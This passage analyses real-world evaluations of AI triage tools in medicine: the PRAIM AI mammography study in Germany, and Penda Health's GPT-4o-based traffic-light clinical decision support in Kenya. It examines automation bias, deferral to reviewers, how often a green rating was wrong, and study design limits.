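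PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's breast-screening programme, examined this effect in routine practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The AI group comprised the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

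The software sorted the AI group's mammograms in three ways:

- It tagged 59% as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
- It marked 1.5% for a "safety net". The radiologist read these without help, and the software showed an alert and the suspicious area only if the radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious.
- It gave no opinion on the remaining 39%, which the radiologists read as usual.

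After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The alerts appear only after the radiologist has decided, which protects the radiologist's own judgement.

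Radiologists read the mammograms tagged normal more quickly, with a median time of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those without an opinion and 99 seconds for the safety net. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, or 1 in about 7,700. In the comparison group, where radiologists did not use the AI viewer, they found 25 among the 107,164 mammograms that the software would have tagged normal, or 1 in about 4,300.

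That gap could mean that the tag made radiologists less careful. But in both groups they sent about 5% of these mammograms for discussion with colleagues, and they recalled slightly more of the women in the AI group, which is evidence against that explanation. There were few cancers, and the groups were not assigned at random, so PRAIM does not establish whether people stay as careful.

The lack of random assignment also affects the main results. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for the "normal" mammograms and switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the old one had better tools for difficult images. Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the statistical adjustment. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, an early stage, and some of these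 would never have become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues need two to three more years of follow-up to learn how many cancers appeared between screenings, and until then the true error rate of the "normal" tag is unknown.

The study also tested the software's features as a package, so it cannot show how much withholding an assessment of the 39% contributed. Radiologists still got some information about those mammograms, because they could see in the worklist which ones lacked the "normal" tag and knew that the software had not cleared them.

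A hospital that can't be sure staff will keep checking its green cases should set the green threshold as if nobody will check them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the "normal" mammograms, the increase in cancers found would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. If the longer follow-up confirms that few cancers were missed, reading those mammograms less carefully would matter little.

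### When only the difficult cases are left

Handing over uncertain cases can leave reviewers with fewer cases but a harder job. At PRAIM's average reading times (39 seconds for "normal" mammograms and 67 for the others), removing the "normal" ones would cut the number of mammograms by 59% but the reading time by only about 46%. The remaining mammograms would take a third longer to read than the average across all mammograms. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of cases would leave too few radiologists. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also rated cases as slightly harder when the software had deferred on some of them.

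Reviewers who see only doubtful cases also have no easy ones to give them a break, and may gradually lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. This would affect trainees most, because they learn from ordinary cases first.

*Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual reply, that radiologists can devote their expertise to complex or ambiguous cases, which may reduce burnout. This is plausible if some of the time saved goes back into those cases. In the Utrecht data, the uncertain exams that reviewers would have received contained no more cancer than the certain ones (8.6 against 9.8 per 1,000), because the certain group included some obvious cancers as well as obvious normals.

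Neither the Utrecht calculation nor Konuk and colleagues' test can show how people perform after months of reading only uncertain cases. A hospital can limit the problem by mixing in a random sample of confident cases. The same sample provides the outcomes needed to check the green tier and gives trainees ordinary cases to learn from.

### Responsibility without the means to meet it

A message such as "the model defers to you" also records that the clinician made the decision. In LaRocco and colleagues' survey, respondents already blamed the clinician slightly more when the AI had reported low confidence. That blame is unfair if the clinician has no time to review the case, lacks the specialist's training or doesn't know why the software declined. The COMPOSER nurses remained responsible for indeterminate patients but received no alert that the software had stopped assessing them.

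*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns against unjustified reliance on people as a failsafe, because people often get used to confirming a machine's results without scrutiny. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that automation bias can make the person reading an image less able to oversee the AI. A hospital that names a clinician as the safeguard may therefore make that person responsible for errors without doing much to prevent them.

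One reply is that the clinician would have been responsible for the same patient without the software. That is a good answer unless the handover leaves the clinician worse off than before, either because the software led the hospital to cut staff or because the notice itself leads to more missed treatment, as it did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

A better response is to equip the reviewer properly. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends a route to expert review and a record of the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. This record shows whether the clinician changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. *Key Considerations* adds that auditors should examine the person and the software together, for example by having a second expert review some cases.

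The reviewer also needs the authority to order another test or pass the case to a specialist. The hospital should answer for the choices only it can make, such as how many cases to hand over and how many reviewers are on duty. It can check those choices by comparing the error rate on handed-over cases with the rate on similar cases before it installed the software. If errors have increased, asking the reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

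## A traffic-light system in routine care: AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. In January 2025, Penda gave half of these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that checks their work for errors during the visit and marks it green, yellow or red. AI Consult has been tested with real patients in two large studies, one of them a randomised trial, and few traffic-light systems have had as much testing.

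### How the tool works

The clinician types into an electronic record with fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician leaves a field, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It uses a separate prompt for each field to request one colour, a reason and a suggested action. The answer arrives in under three seconds on average.

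| Colour | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | A ringing bell | Nothing, but a click opens the advice |
| Red | A pop-up | Acknowledge it before going on |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the plan or leave it alone. If the clinician changes something, the model checks the record again and may return a different colour.

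*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* gives the example of a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. The clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites, although the stool test had found none. AI Consult showed a red alert, and the clinician removed the drug.

The colour rates the clinician's work, not the model's confidence. The model picks it directly, without using a confidence score. The prompts require exactly one colour every time, so the model can't abstain when the record contains too little information to judge. No colour triggers a referral, although the advice may suggest one. Green therefore means proceed, yellow means mild caution, and red means strong caution.

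An early design showed nothing when the model flagged no concerns, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The green tick also shows that the check has finished, but a busy clinician could easily take it as approval of the plan.

### Thresholds written in words

Penda's staff set the boundaries between colours by describing each one in the prompt and adding examples. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history set off too many red alerts. The requests for missing details were reasonable, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' note-taking too drastically, so Penda made the rule more lenient. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. These choices are sensible, but they were based on what staff would accept, not on an estimate of the harm from each kind of mistake.

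A threshold written in words can also contradict itself. The prompt for vital signs puts a breathing complaint with no recorded oxygen level or breathing rate under yellow, but further down it puts the same gap under red. Two similar children could get different colours, and a new version of the model could change which colour it gives without anyone editing the prompt.

Red covers both probable harm and severe harm, which are two of the five meanings a colour can have. Penda's designers reason that red alerts are therefore likely to be right and can safely interrupt the clinician. That follows for probable harm but not for severe harm, since a possible heart attack deserves an alert even if most such alerts turn out to be false. In the prompts' examples, red can mean suspected pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), an anaemia missing from the list of diagnoses, an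 antibiotic for a viral illness, or an unrecorded breathing rate. Suspected pre-eclampsia needs action within minutes, but the colour doesn't distinguish it from the rest. The same records also contain a colour scale for the arm measurement that detects malnutrition in small children, on which red means severe malnutrition.

Penda's published account gives no target error rate for any colour. The first study later measured how often each colour coincided with an error, and the results for green are not reassuring.

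### The 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI studied the tool in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Some clinicians left before the study began, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The model also checked the records of clinicians without the tool but hid the colours, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

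A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group they came from. The main results cover the period from March onwards. The error rates in this table are calculated from the paper's relative and absolute reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
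| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians judged strictly, counting an antibiotic with a broader range than necessary as an error. About half of the treatment plans still contained an error when the clinician had the tool.

At the start, 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool drew a red alert on the first check of at least one field. With five separate checks, an 11% chance of red on each would produce about that share if they were independent. By the end of the study the share had fallen to 35%, while it stayed at 45 to 50% in the group without the tool. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid triggering red alerts in the first place. They may have become better at medicine, or just better at writing notes that don't trigger red, but the physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the improvement was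 real.

Penda also tracked the share of visits that were still red at the last check. At first it was 35 to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were barely changing what clinicians did. The cry-wolf effect could explain that, but so could slow software and pop-ups that did not always appear. Penda fixed the software and, from March, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians who had the tool. It also told each of these clinicians how their share of visits left red compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

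Only the clinicians with the tool received coaching, which complicates the main result. In February, before the coaching began, they made 4% fewer treatment errors than the clinicians without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The 13% reduction is therefore the combined effect of a better-working tool, more practice with it and several weeks of attention from managers. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

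Patient outcomes did not clearly differ between the two groups. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls.

Ten of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Hiding the groups from the panel guards against the most obvious bias, but both organisations had reason to hope for a good result.

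### Two deaths

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the group without it. One patient died in each group.

The patient in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model had produced several red alerts with advice to examine the heart and lungs more closely, but the clinician could not see them. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The model again produced several red alerts, with advice to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this happened early in the study, when red pop-ups did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements.

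The researchers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used the tool correctly. That is plausible, since the alerts described the right problem in each case. But a red alert before a death is weaker evidence than it seems, because many ordinary visits also end in red. The infant's case shows more clearly that a correct alert can't help if it doesn't appear on the screen. Testing the model alone would not reveal this fault.

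The paper reports no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. But in three reports from the group with the tool, it failed to suggest a safer course. One involved a child wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer, another a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and the third an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. The researchers count these as harm that the tool did not prevent. A false green, which wrongly tells a clinician that all is well, would fall into the same category, so the finding of no active harm is less reassuring than it sounds.

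### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more independent trial in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Three of the 15 authors worked at Penda, and two of them hold stock options in it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial.

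The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know each patient's group decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. On these raw counts, the odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

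The result probably reversed because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients at one clinic and 1,088 of the 1,489 at another, but only 90 of the 675 at a third. A made-up example shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
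| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but it looks harmful overall because most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where failure is more common. A few busy clinicians with unusual results could distort the raw totals in a similar way, so the adjusted figure is the better guide.

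Neither figure shows a benefit, however. The raw one points toward harm, and the interval around the adjusted one runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. Five fewer failures per 1,000 would still be well worth having. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would prevent about 2,000 failures for roughly $16,000 in model fees, at the trial's cost of four cents a patient.

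The timing may also have hidden part of any effect. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same clinics plus one more. Some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably just spent weeks using it, and the first study suggests they would have kept some of what they learned. GPT-4o is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, so a newer model might do better.

The clinicians' records did improve. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). But the tool lets clinicians copy its suggestions into the notes, so a record can improve more than the care it describes. The groups did not differ on narrower measures of care, such as correct use of antibiotics for fever or diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition.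 The University of Birmingham, which employs several of the trial's authors, based the headline of its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, on the better records and not on the trial's main outcome.

Six patients died during the trial and 27 went into hospital. The reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call it safe but warn that a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare harms. By one estimate, detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

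### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts from the trial and the clinicians' responses to it.

| Question | Answer | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely | 494 |
| | Mostly | 424 |
| | Neutral | 40 |
| | Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| | Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully | 195 |
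| | Partly | 573 |
| | Not at all | 232 |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes | 284 |
| | No | 716 |

The panel therefore approved of 91.8% of the advice but disapproved of 71.6% of the responses. Clinicians ignored fewer than a quarter of the alerts, so most of the responses the panel faulted must have been ones that followed the advice in part. If the panel faulted every clinician who ignored an alert and none who followed one fully, it must have faulted 484 of the 573 partial responses. In a partial response, a clinician might order the suggested test but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

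Clinicians usually responded to the pop-up in some way but rarely did everything it recommended, which is a different problem from the cry-wolf effect. In the trial, nobody coached or ranked them to make them comply. Patients' wishes may also matter, because a clinician who follows a red alert about antibiotics may lose the patient to a nearby pharmacy. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one.

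The 91.8% reflects whether the panel judged the advice safe and appropriate, not whether the red alerts were right. Advice to record the breathing rate meets that standard even when the missing number would have changed nothing, so the review can't show how many of the 1,000 visits needed an interruption. The panel also worked from the records, while the clinician saw the patient, so some of the "unjustified" responses may have had unrecorded reasons.

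An earlier review raised the more worrying possibility that clinicians take up bad advice more readily than good. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when AI Consult had no colours and clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of those (58%). In 547 visits the clinician's notes contained a safety concern, and the advice led to a full or partial correction in only 118 of those (22%).

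The comparison is less alarming than it looks. When the researchers re-examined the advice they had classed as a major concern, they found that most of it involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician "adopts" such advice by keeping the original plan, while good advice usually requires changing it. But the finding points to a danger in the newer version, which would show a green tick when it endorsed a wrong plan.

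### How often green was wrong

The trial's safety review covered only red alerts. The 2025 study did include green ratings. The researchers compared the colour at the last check of each part of the visit with the physicians' ratings, using data from both groups of clinicians. They presented the result as evidence that the colours track quality, not as a test of the green tier.

| Part of the visit | Errors when red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
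|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

So one in five green diagnoses and one in three green treatment plans contained an error. For tests, the colour was uninformative. About 32% of diagnoses across all visits contained an error, so a green rating lowered the odds of a diagnostic error by a little under half, far less than in the earlier prevalence example.

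These figures are rough. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed, and the published agreement scores imply that two of them would disagree in about a third of cases on whether a diagnosis was wrong. Random disagreement makes the error rates for the colours look more alike than they are, so the true rate for green could be lower. But the raters and the model used the same notes, so if the clinician never asked about an important symptom, the resulting error would not appear in the table. Many of the errors that do appear would have done little harm, so the table can't show how often green was shown despite a dangerous mistake.

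A proper test of green would start from a random sample of green results and would need three things that the Kenyan studies lack:

- A definition of a dangerous error, such as missing a condition that needs treatment the same day.
- A source of truth outside the notes. A second clinician could examine the patient before they leave, or researchers could follow every sampled patient until the outcome is clear.
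- Enough cases. By the earlier arithmetic, a claim of fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 needs about 3,000 green results with none. The tool produced more than 8,000 results a day in 2025, so the shortage would be of physicians to check them.

The test would have to cover each of the five prompts separately, since green was informative for diagnoses but not for medical tests. Penda could run it with the colours hidden, as it did for half of its clinicians in 2025, to measure the model without influencing clinicians. Penda would then have to show the tick to some clinicians and a neutral "check complete" to others to find out whether the tick makes them less careful.

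Within a year of the trial's publication in June 2026, Agweyu and colleagues plan to publish the colours, the advice and the experts' ratings for the 2,000 visits they reviewed in depth. Anyone could then count the errors that received a green tick in a second set of visits, though still only those that a reader can find in the notes.
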